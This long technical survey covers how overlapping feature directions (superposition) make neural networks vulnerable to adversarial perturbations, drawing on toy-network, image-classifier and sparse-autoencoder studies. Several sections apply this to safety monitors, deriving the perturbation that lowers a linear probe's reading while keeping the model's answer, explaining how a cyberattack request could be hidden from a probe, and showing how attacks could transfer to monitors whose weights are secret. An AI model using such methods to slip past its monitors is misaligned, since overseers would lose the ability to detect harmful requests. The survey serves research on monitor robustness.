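Researchers don't know all the feature directions of a large language model, so they can't say exactly how much the directions overlap. In a small network trained on artificial data, they choose the features, can read every direction from the weights, and can vary the overlap to see whether attacks become easier. Networks with more overlap have generally been more vulnerable, but one exception shows that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

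### A network that compresses and reconstructs

The network that Elhage and colleagues attacked takes a list z of m feature values as its input. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a higher S means sparser features. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = Az, and then tries to reconstruct it:

ẑ = ReLU(AᵀAz + c).

The model computes the overlap of h with each feature's direction, adds a constant from the list c, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). Training adjusts A and c to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

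The experimenter controls the overlap indirectly, through S. The trained network stores about one feature per dimension when all the features are always active, and more when they are sparse, because sparse features rarely interfere with each other. A stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by d gives the stored features per dimension, which is lower than m/d if the network has dropped some features.

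The attacker could change z by a vector up to one tenth as long as the average input. Elhage and colleagues first searched for attacks with gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error. This often failed on very sparse inputs, because a reading clipped to zero doesn't respond to small changes, which leaves no slope to follow. So they used AᵀA to calculate the perturbation that moves each feature's reading most, and kept the most damaging one.

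Vulnerability rose more than threefold as features began to share dimensions, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The earlier result on capacity may explain this, since the largest possible squared change in a reading is proportional to 1/C_i, which equals the number of features per dimension if the stored features share the dimensions equally.

### Thirty levels of sparsity

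Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, lowering the share of active features from 100 percent in the first to 10 percent in the last. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Gorton and Lewis relied mainly on a different attack, because attacking a single feature may not cause the largest total error. Their attack adds a little noise to the input, which helps with the missing slopes, and then takes one step in the direction that most increases the total error. Vulnerability again rose with overlap, apart from one dip.

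Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the overlap, so the data could be causing the trend. Gorton and Lewis think the change in data would bias the result the other way. With fewer active features, more outputs are clipped to zero, which should make a network harder to attack.

Adversarial training offers a check because it changes the overlap between features without changing the sparsity of the data. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the ordinary networks. In one pair they compared in detail, mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

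This check isn't conclusive, because adversarial training may also improve robustness in other ways. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would predict. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, using attacks on randomly chosen features. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition took large perturbations, 80 percent as long as the input. In image classifiers, however, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features while making the classifiers more robust.

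### Why opposite pairs resist small attacks

The dip appears where the networks arrange their features in antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in exactly opposite directions. Each dimension then holds two features, and each feature overlaps only with its partner. Elhage and colleagues found that networks keep this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but they conjecture that some patterns of interference are easier to attack than others. A calculation in the plane supports this. If the plane holds four features as two antipodal pairs and c is zero, the two readings in a pair are always equal and opposite, so clipping sets at least one of them to zero. A perturbation of length η can then change the reconstruction by at most 1.41η.

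Now suppose the plane holds only three features, 120 degrees apart, and two of them are equally active. An attacker who raises one and lowers the other changes both readings and moves the reconstruction by 1.5η. The plane with three features is therefore easier to attack than the plane with four.

An attack on a single reading would give the opposite ranking. It can move a reading by 1.41η with the two pairs but only 1.22η with the three features. The squares of these numbers, 2 and 1.5, equal the numbers of features per dimension, which may be why the 2022 attack follows that measure so closely.

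Antipodal pairs resist the dense attacker's small shifts, but a sparse attacker can hide a feature by switching on just one other, its partner in the pair. If both features are active at equal strength, they cancel, so no decoder can detect either of them.

In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, networks tended to pair features that never occurred together, representing them in opposite directions. If language models do the same, the best way to hide a request for help with a cyberattack from a monitor might be to add something that never accompanied such requests in the training data.

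Adversarial training might encourage this arrangement. When Elimadi repeated Gorton and Lewis's experiment, the adversarially trained networks tended to keep features whose overlaps with all the others added up to nearly −1. Elimadi interprets this as a preference for antipodal pairs. But when three features are 120 degrees apart, each one's overlaps with the other two also add up to −1, so the sum alone doesn't identify the arrangement.

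### The most damaging perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied networks that classify their input instead of reconstructing it. Each of m classes has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the input x into h = Ax, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes. It then computes a score ⟨b_c, h⟩ for each class c and chooses the class with the highest score. The networks chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

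Each column of A is the direction of one input. After training, all the inputs for a class had roughly the same direction, which was also close to b_c, the vector used to read out the class's score. Each class therefore behaves like one feature whose direction also serves as its probe.

This task let Stevinson and colleagues recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually have to assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.

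Suppose that an attacker wants the network to choose a target class t instead of the source class s. Adding δ to the input adds Aδ to the activation, so the lead of t over s grows by

⟨b_t − b_s, Aδ⟩ = ⟨Aᵀ(b_t − b_s), δ⟩.

For a given length of δ, this inner product is largest when δ has the same direction as the other vector. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Aᵀ(b_t − b_s).

Under the formula, the attacker changes input i in proportion to ⟨a_i, b_t − b_s⟩. If the class directions are perpendicular, this changes only the evidence for the source and target classes, but if they overlap, the attacker gains by also changing the evidence for unrelated classes.

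Stevinson and colleagues use a small example to show that the amount of compression doesn't determine the attack. They compare two arrangements of three classes in a plane, which have the same compression. Each class has one input, classes 1 and 2 are at right angles, and the attacker wants to move from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 is midway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so changing its input doesn't help. An attack of size η can then raise the lead of class 2 over class 1 by 1.41η. If class 3 is instead 45 degrees from class 1 and 135 degrees from class 2, lowering its input helps more than any other single change, and the same size of attack can raise the lead by 2η.

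The authors compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the slope while keeping the perturbation within the size limit. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

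Random perturbations had a similarity of about 0. Clipping negative scores to zero barely changed the results for 30 and 90 classes. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs, as a query attacker might, still had a similarity of 0.79.

The close match is limited evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. In a linear network, the gradient of the target's score minus the source's score is exactly Aᵀ(b_t − b_s), so a competent gradient search will move in roughly that direction whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues note that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source.

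An independent replication in 2026 supports this caution. When the researchers gave each class its own dimension, attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. They also selected random perturbations that succeeded, and their similarities to the formula were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three networks. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from selecting successful attacks. Comparing networks with and without overlap is a stronger test.

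### Removing the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues' networks learned perpendicular class directions when they had as many dimensions as classes. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the perturbation sizes the researchers tested. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of dimensions and increased the number of classes. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the networks classified correctly under attack, along with the results of the replication.

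| Classes per dimension | Original, d = 2 | Replication, d = 2 | Original, d = 5 | Replication, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls steadily with overlap in all four columns. The exact figures depend on how the networks were trained and attacked. The replication trained its networks for four times as many steps and used a stronger search. Where accuracy is below 100 in the first row, some of the errors may be on inputs that the network would have got wrong without an attack.

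The two sets of results disagree about whether extra width helps at a fixed ratio. In the original, models with five dimensions were more robust than models with two at every ratio above 1. In the replication, the five-dimensional models did worse at a ratio of 2, about the same at 3 and better at 4. This disagreement makes it hard to extrapolate to the standing example, which has 4,096 dimensions and about 244 features per dimension.

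Adding classes also makes the task harder, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. No experiment can completely separate this effect from that of overlap, since a layer with more classes than dimensions can't have all its class directions perpendicular. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the 1,000 failed attacks, which were on a network with more dimensions per class rather than one that avoided overlap at the same width.

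Stevinson and colleagues came closer to separating them by keeping one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training, while the rest still overlapped. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts, because its direction has no overlap with b_t − b_s.

Changes to the other inputs don't affect the class's score, just as they wouldn't affect the score of a monitored feature with its own dimension. An attacker could still change the class's own evidence or raise the score of a competing class.

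### Attacks that transfer between networks

The attackers above could read the weights of the network they attacked. Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether an attack designed on one network works on another that was trained separately. They used three kinds of training data:

- In the uncorrelated data, the inputs were independent.
- In the paired data, each input tended to be active together with an input from one other class.
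- In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a circle, and neighbours on the circle tended to be active together.

Across 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data, attacks transferred 5 percent of the time with uncorrelated data, 33 percent with paired data and 98 percent with globally correlated data. The patterns of overlap also became more alike. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between the overlaps in different networks rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then to 0.92.

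The formula explains why similar overlaps lead to similar attacks. Suppose that one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, so that A becomes QA and each b_c becomes Qb_c, where Q is a rotation. The best perturbation for the second network is

(QA)ᵀ(Qb_t − Qb_s) = AᵀQᵀQ(b_t − b_s) = Aᵀ(b_t − b_s),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The two networks have completely different weights but the same best attack.

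Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore protect its monitor less than expected. An attacker could train a probe for the same property on a public model and design attacks against that probe. Whether the attacks would transfer depends on how similarly the two models arrange their features. Ordinary text contains many correlations, but the toy results don't show how far those correlations would determine the arrangement of a million feature directions. Even in the globally correlated data, the similarity between networks fell from 0.92 with six classes to 0.80 with ninety.

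### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

These experiments show that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and suggest that overlap may be the main weakness only when capacity is scarce.

The classification task is also designed to exclude weakness to small changes spread over many inputs. Suppose a class has 100 inputs, and an attacker raises each by 0.02. The perturbation has a length of only 0.2, but it adds 2 to the evidence for that class. In an image, a change like this could fool a classifier while remaining almost invisible, even if no features overlapped. In the toy task, it is a real increase in the evidence, and if it changes the correct answer, the attack doesn't count as a success. This makes the task good for isolating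 the effect of overlap, but unsuitable for measuring how much of a real network's vulnerability is due to overlap.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether this mechanism is necessary and how common it is in deep networks. The toy experiments can't settle the question, since they have at most five features per dimension and the experimenters chose all the features in advance.

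### From the network's outputs to a monitor

All these attacks target the network's own reconstruction or classification, and none of the experiments includes a separate monitor. For a linear probe on the same layer, though, the algebra is the same. If the probe has weights b, adding δ to the input changes its reading by

⟨b, Aδ⟩ = ⟨Aᵀb, δ⟩.

Choosing δ ∝ −Aᵀb is therefore the most effective way to lower the reading. The comparison between two classes is already a linear probe, with weights b_t − b_s and a threshold of zero. Its reading shows which class has the higher score.

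Evading a monitor is harder in one respect, because the attacker still needs a useful answer from the model. In a linear network, keeping the scores ⟨b_c, h⟩ fixed requires δ to be perpendicular to every Aᵀb_c. The best evasion is then the part of −Aᵀb that is perpendicular to all of these vectors.

How far the attacker can lower the monitor's reading while keeping the required scores fixed depends on what the monitor reads. If its weights are a combination of the weights for those scores, the attacker can't lower the reading without changing the answer. If the monitor reads something that hardly affects the scores, keeping them fixed barely limits the attacker. A monitor for a property that the model doesn't use in its answer could therefore be easier to evade than one for a property the answer depends on.

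The toy networks also learned their directions together with the vectors that read them, so training could reduce the interference that affected their own task. A probe added after training reads directions that were not trained to reduce interference with it.

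## Experiments on trained image models

Unlike a toy network, a network trained on photographs has known feature directions only at its final layer, where each class c has a vector b_c that produces the class's score. Stevinson and colleagues used these vectors to look for the toy mechanism in image classifiers. The attacks followed the pattern of overlap between classes, but the classifiers were about as easy to attack when there was little overlap.

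### The pattern of an attack

Most of the networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches. They learned to classify small photographs from either CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, such as truck and horse, or CIFAR-100, which has 100. Stevinson and colleagues added a bottleneck just before the final layer and varied its width from one dimension per five classes to one per class. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range.

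For each successful attack, the researchers computed two lists, each with one number per class. The *input profile* shows how strongly the perturbation δ pushes each class's score. Its entry for class c is ⟨g_c, δ⟩, where g_c is the change to the pixels that raises c's score fastest. The *latent profile* depends only on the weights of the final layer. For an attack from source class s to target class t, its entry for class c is ⟨b_c, b_t − b_s⟩.

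If attacks exploit overlap as they did in the toy networks, the two profiles should be similar. In one attack that changed the model's classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between the profiles across all classes, excluding s and t because any successful attack changes those two in the expected direction.

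| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: mean overlap | CIFAR-100: correlation | CIFAR-100: mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Mean overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class vectors. Mean overlap and the correlation both fall as the bottleneck widens. The correlation fell in the same way on two other image datasets, and when the attacker could make changes up to four times as large.

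For the narrowest bottlenecks, however, the correlation should be compared with a positive baseline rather than zero. An attack that shifts the bottleneck's activation by Δh changes the score of class c by very nearly ⟨b_c, Δh⟩, so the correlation mainly measures whether Δh points in the same direction as b_t − b_s. For ten classes evenly spaced in a plane, with all ten included, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. This angle is below 90 degrees for any attack that raises t's score relative to s's, so random directions that do so would give an average correlation of 0.64.

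At the other extreme, if all the class vectors are perpendicular, the latent profile is zero for every class except s and t, so there is nothing left to predict. Part of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 therefore comes from the measure itself. The correlation also describes what successful attacks look like but doesn't measure how easy they are to find.

Networks trained separately on the same images developed similar patterns of overlap. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between their patterns ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cat and dog had similar vectors. In the toy networks, attacks transferred best when the patterns were this similar. The similarity disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on 14 million other images. That network made almost no errors on CIFAR-10, and its class vectors were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied between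 training runs.

### Crowding in a wide layer

An added bottleneck is artificial, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without one. The final layer took all 384 dimensions as input to distinguish only ten classes. They varied the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that tends to make a network use fewer of its dimensions. They defined the effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in the activations.

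| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The correlation rises most steeply when the effective dimension falls just below the number of classes. A layer's nominal width can therefore overstate how much room its features have. This may also be true of the 4,096 dimensions in the standing example, whose features would then be more crowded than the ratio of 244 indicates. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary weight decay may create vulnerabilities in this way, but their evidence is again the correlation between profiles, not a rise in successful attacks.

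### Accuracy with and without an attack

A narrow bottleneck also makes a classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the vision transformers classified 59 percent of ordinary test images correctly with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 89 percent with a ten-dimensional one. The attack pattern might therefore result from poor classification.

Results from ResNet-50, another type of network, make this unlikely. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 83 percent for every bottleneck width, yet the correlation between the profiles fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the bottleneck widened. On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied only between 94.5 and 97.2 percent, while the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

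Stevinson and colleagues also compared attacks with ordinary damage to images, such as blur, noise and simulated bad weather. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the vision transformers classified correctly.

| Dimensions per class | Ordinary images | Damaged images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
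| 1.0 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Accuracy on damaged images rises and falls with accuracy on ordinary ones, while accuracy under attack is low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack isn't simply due to too little capacity.

The last column is also some evidence against the idea that overlap between classes causes most of the vulnerability. Mean overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 between the first row and the last, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The attack overturned about 80 percent of the correct answers in the narrowest networks and about 85 percent in the widest. In the toy networks, by contrast, no attack succeeded once every class had its own dimension.

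The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference between the narrow and wide networks, since random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. A weaker attack might reveal one. The bottleneck also changes only the last step of the network, so features may still overlap in the twelve layers before it. But the result is equally consistent with causes unrelated to overlap.

### Robust networks and sparse autoencoders

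Studying earlier layers requires an estimate of their features. To get one, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of different versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Other researchers had adversarially trained these versions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with attack sizes that varied by version from no attack to perturbations of length 5.

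Whether limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition. If more features share a layer, an SAE of fixed size has more directions to learn, and more features are likely to be active at once. The SAE is also more likely to wrongly represent one strong feature as several weak ones.

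This evidence is indirect because other changes can also make activations easier to reconstruct. Suppose one network stores 20 features in perpendicular directions and usually activates all of them, while another stores 100 overlapping features but activates one at a time. An SAE that can use eight directions at a time will do much better on the second network, even though that network's features overlap more. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation for their result, but Shi and colleagues note that possible confounds remain untested.

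Attacks also activated more SAE features. On ordinary images, an average of 126 were active in the last stage of ResNet18. An attack that took many small steps raised this to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it to 128. In the earlier stages, the stronger attack increased the number by 10 to 40 percent.

This increase matters because a sparse decoder's guarantee covers only inputs with at most k active features. If a designer set k from ordinary images, attacked images could have almost three times that many active features. But the stronger attack wasn't designed to keep the number low, so the result doesn't show that an attacker needs to activate so many.

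Rewriting an activation with an SAE doesn't remove the attack either. In a preliminary experiment on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on successfully attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 percent in the early and middle layers. In the last layer it rose to 11 percent, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 100 to 86 percent.

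### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to count features instead. For each SAE feature i, they calculated its share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, but about 1.2 when one feature has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives the number of effective features per dimension, and Bereska and colleagues take a value above 1 to mean superposition.

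Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that stored up to 20 features in 5 dimensions. The count based on SAE activations had a correlation of 0.94 with a count based on the networks' own weights. When they compressed networks that had learned to sort or reverse short sequences, the ratio rose to about 1 and stopped there, and with further compression the networks began to fail. This result is plausible because features in such tasks are probably active too often to share dimensions.

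The absolute count is less reliable. When the sparsity penalty on an SAE's activations was too weak, F kept growing with the SAE's dictionary size because the SAE split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts from identical SAEs instead of reading them as literal numbers of features.

Their estimates for the language model Pythia-70M illustrate the uncertainty. For one layer with 512 dimensions, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, or about 11 per dimension, while the figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. Both are far below the 244 per dimension of the standing example, but the SAE had only 64 directions per dimension, so the measure could not have exceeded 64.

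The count also gives little weight to rare features, which an attacker can use as easily as common ones. In the same layer, about 21,000 SAE features were active at least occasionally. That number may be more relevant than 5,600 for estimating how many features a sparse attacker could use.

The main experiments tested whether adversarial training reduces the effective count, as Elhage and colleagues' conjecture seemed to predict. Bereska and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, clothing, or the objects in CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of the attacks used in training, the number of classes and the width of the networks.

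Adversarial training raised the effective number of features when the networks had to distinguish only two classes, sometimes doubling it, but cut it by up to 60 percent with ten classes. The effect also varied with width. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by as much as fourfold in the late layers. The increase disappeared when Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, and that without it they lose features that can't be protected.

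### Whether a higher count refutes the conjecture

The results for ResNet-18 seem to conflict. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs could reconstruct the activations of robust versions more easily, which they took to mean less superposition, but Bereska and colleagues found a higher effective number of features in the late layers. The networks were trained on different images, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. Both could also be true of the same network, because SAE error depends heavily on how many features are active on a single image, while the effective number depends on how evenly activity is distributed over the whole dataset. A network that used a few features for each image, but different ones each time, would have a low SAE error and a high effective number of features.

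Neither measure uses the angles between feature directions, so neither directly shows how much the features overlap. The effective count can also change for reasons unrelated to attacks. In another experiment by Bereska and colleagues, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half. They think each feature then occupies several neurons redundantly, which leaves room for fewer features.

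The rising counts refute the simplest form of the conjecture, that adversarial training always makes a network store fewer features, but not the claim that interference makes networks vulnerable. Bereska and colleagues report most changes relative to the same network without adversarial training, so a doubled count may still be smaller than the number of neurons. The features could then all have perpendicular directions. This is most plausible for wide networks with simple tasks, which is where the increases occurred.

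Even if the features do overlap, this may not make the model less robust, because in the toy experiments some arrangements resisted small attacks better than other arrangements with fewer features. The estimated trends also combine measurements on ordinary and attacked images, and attacks can activate additional features. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition affects robustness, and propose experiments that limit superposition directly and then measure robustness.

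Even an accurate count for the whole layer would be of limited use for monitoring, because only overlaps with a monitor's own probe affect its reading.

### Attacks that need no overlap

Removing overlap eliminates only the interference in a probe's reading. In the main rival explanations of adversarial examples, small changes to an input alter the value of the feature itself, so even a probe with no interference would accurately measure a value that is already wrong.

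One of these explanations attributes adversarial examples to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered images so that a network assigned them to a different class, then labeled them with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

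Gorton and Lewis reply that overlap would produce the same result, because a perturbation that exploits interference also activates combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a pattern is robust depends partly on how the network stores it. The same pattern could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that affect the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

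Elimadi connects the two explanations in a different order. He treats the weak features that adversarial training removed from his toy networks as non-robust. If he is right, overlap fell partly because training removed these features, so reducing overlap by other means might not make a network as robust.

However, the chosen values made the weak features almost impossible to protect. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, but the attack could change the input by a length of roughly 1, which is more than enough to erase or imitate any one of them.

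In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a second explanation, that many tiny changes add up because networks behave almost linearly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size but varying sign. Changing every value by 2/255 of the maximum, in the more damaging direction, moves the score as much as switching 24 values from zero to the maximum. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical effect would be about 55 times smaller.

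This calculation applies even to a network that stores only one feature, so it doesn't require features to overlap. The toy classification task excluded such attacks by design. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes attacks possible, but argue that overlap determines which directions are sensitive.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. They studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed that threshold. They then estimated the number of dimensions along which the samples varied substantially.

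For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the set of images confidently assigned to one class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. The set of natural images of one class had about 10. Few images are far from a set that extends in almost every direction, so a small change to a picture of a dog should be enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat. CLIP gave similar results for meaningful descriptions and for a string of random letters.

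Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the effect by modelling the set as an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's average squared distance from a random image is about 500 when it has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 corresponds to a perturbation of length 7, and an attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a length of only about 1.7. The model shows why more dimensions should make attacks easier, but it doesn't explain why such small attacks work.

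The better evidence is a comparison of 18 networks, in which those whose confident sets had fewer dimensions were more robust, and images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had confident sets with far more dimensions than natural images have. The comparison doesn't establish which causes which, because any training method that makes a network robust might also reduce the dimension of these sets.

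Linear monitors have a similar problem even if no features overlap. A probe's threshold divides the whole 4,096-dimensional activation space in two, and the probe classifies every activation on one side as harmless, including those unlike anything in its training data. Giving the monitored feature its own direction would protect it from interference, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from finding an unusual way to ask for the same help without activating the feature.

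## How overcomplete language models are

A language model's designers choose its width, d, but nobody knows how many features it stores, m, or how many are active at once, k. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, plausible values of m run from a few thousand to tens of millions. This uncertainty matters little for a sparse attack, because an attacker can fool a typical linear probe with seven or eight well-chosen features whether the layer has 128,000 random directions or 34 million. The value of k matters more, but the evidence about it is weaker.

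### Tokens and neurons

The simplest measure of overcompleteness is the number of vocabulary tokens per activation dimension. To predict the next token, Llama 3 8B computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in its last-layer activation for each of its more than 128,000 tokens. Each sum is a linear probe, so the model has about 31 probes per dimension. Some of these probes must interfere with each other, but the model still predicts ordinary text well.

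At the input, each position holds one token, so only one of these features is active there. A larger vocabulary increases m but not k. Attention then brings in information from other positions, which increases k.

A second count uses neurons. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each neuron in it produces one number. The neuron multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The residual stream is a vector of d numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and many monitors also read it.

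Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron adds a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. A probe halfway through the model reads the stream after only 16 layers have added to it, which leaves 229,376 neurons, or 56 per dimension. Qwen3-8B, a similar model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of activating each one.

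If neurons are the features, anyone with the model's weights can look up their directions instead of estimating them. But neurons are far from sparse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and measured how many each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 across all its layers and the largest needed 286,000. OLMo 7B needed 105,000 and Granite 8B 170,000.

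A decoder can identify every possible set of k active features only if k is at most d/2, which is 2,048 here. With tens of thousands of active neurons, no decoder that reads only the stream can always identify which neurons are active. If 50,000 neurons wrote in random directions with equal strength, typical interference on a reading would be about 3.5 times the signal. Later layers evidently read the stream better than that, probably because many neurons write the same features together or a few write much more strongly than the rest, so we can't infer the number of features in the stream from the number of neurons.

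### Estimates from sparse autoencoders

An SAE's dictionary can be larger than either count. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some entries responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. A layer of 4,096 dimensions that held 34 million features would have about 8,300 per dimension.

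SAEs also provide most of the estimates of k. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAEBench, that ranks SAEs with 40 to 200 active entries per token. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) reports 10 to 20 for the parts of GPT-2 that determine where attention goes. But the designer largely chooses these numbers through a target or a penalty. An SAE allowed too few active entries learns mixtures of correlated features, and one allowed too many learns other mixtures that fit the data without matching the true features.

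Even large dictionaries leave part of the activation unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of entries. The formula gives 22 percent for a million entries and about 20 percent for 34 million. The floor of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested. Some of the remainder has structure, since a linear function of the activation could partly predict it.

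A remainder of this size would hardly affect a linear probe on ordinary inputs. Suppose that 20 nearly perpendicular features at strength 1 account for 80 percent of the activation's squared length. The remainder then has a length of about 2.2. If it points in a random direction, it typically changes the output of a probe of length one by 2.2/64, or 0.035. But the guarantee for the search over all sets of features in the earlier random layer covered only movements of length up to about 0.2. The remainder's length of 2.2 exceeds that limit before an attacker does anything, so the guarantee does not cover such a layer.

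The part an SAE leaves unexplained can also matter to the model more than its size suggests. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of one of that year's best SAEs usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have changed since then, but a small unexplained share of the variation still doesn't guarantee a small loss of information.

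Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how loss falls with model width, d. They argued that interference should make loss fall as 1/d, because random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Across open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 instead of 1. At that exponent, doubling the width would remove about 47 percent of the width-dependent loss, compared with the predicted 50 percent.

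Shi and colleagues think this supports crowding in the model's output step, where Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features, but does not prove what drives loss throughout the network. The fit also cannot be used to estimate m, the number of features, because once features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap stays close to 1/d whether a layer holds 30 features per dimension or 8,000.

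### Why dictionary size does not count features

An SAE's designer chooses how many entries it has, and its training objective can reward having more entries than there are features. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, which had two features by construction. Over a wide range of settings, a dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the combined penalty for error and activity than the best dictionary of two.

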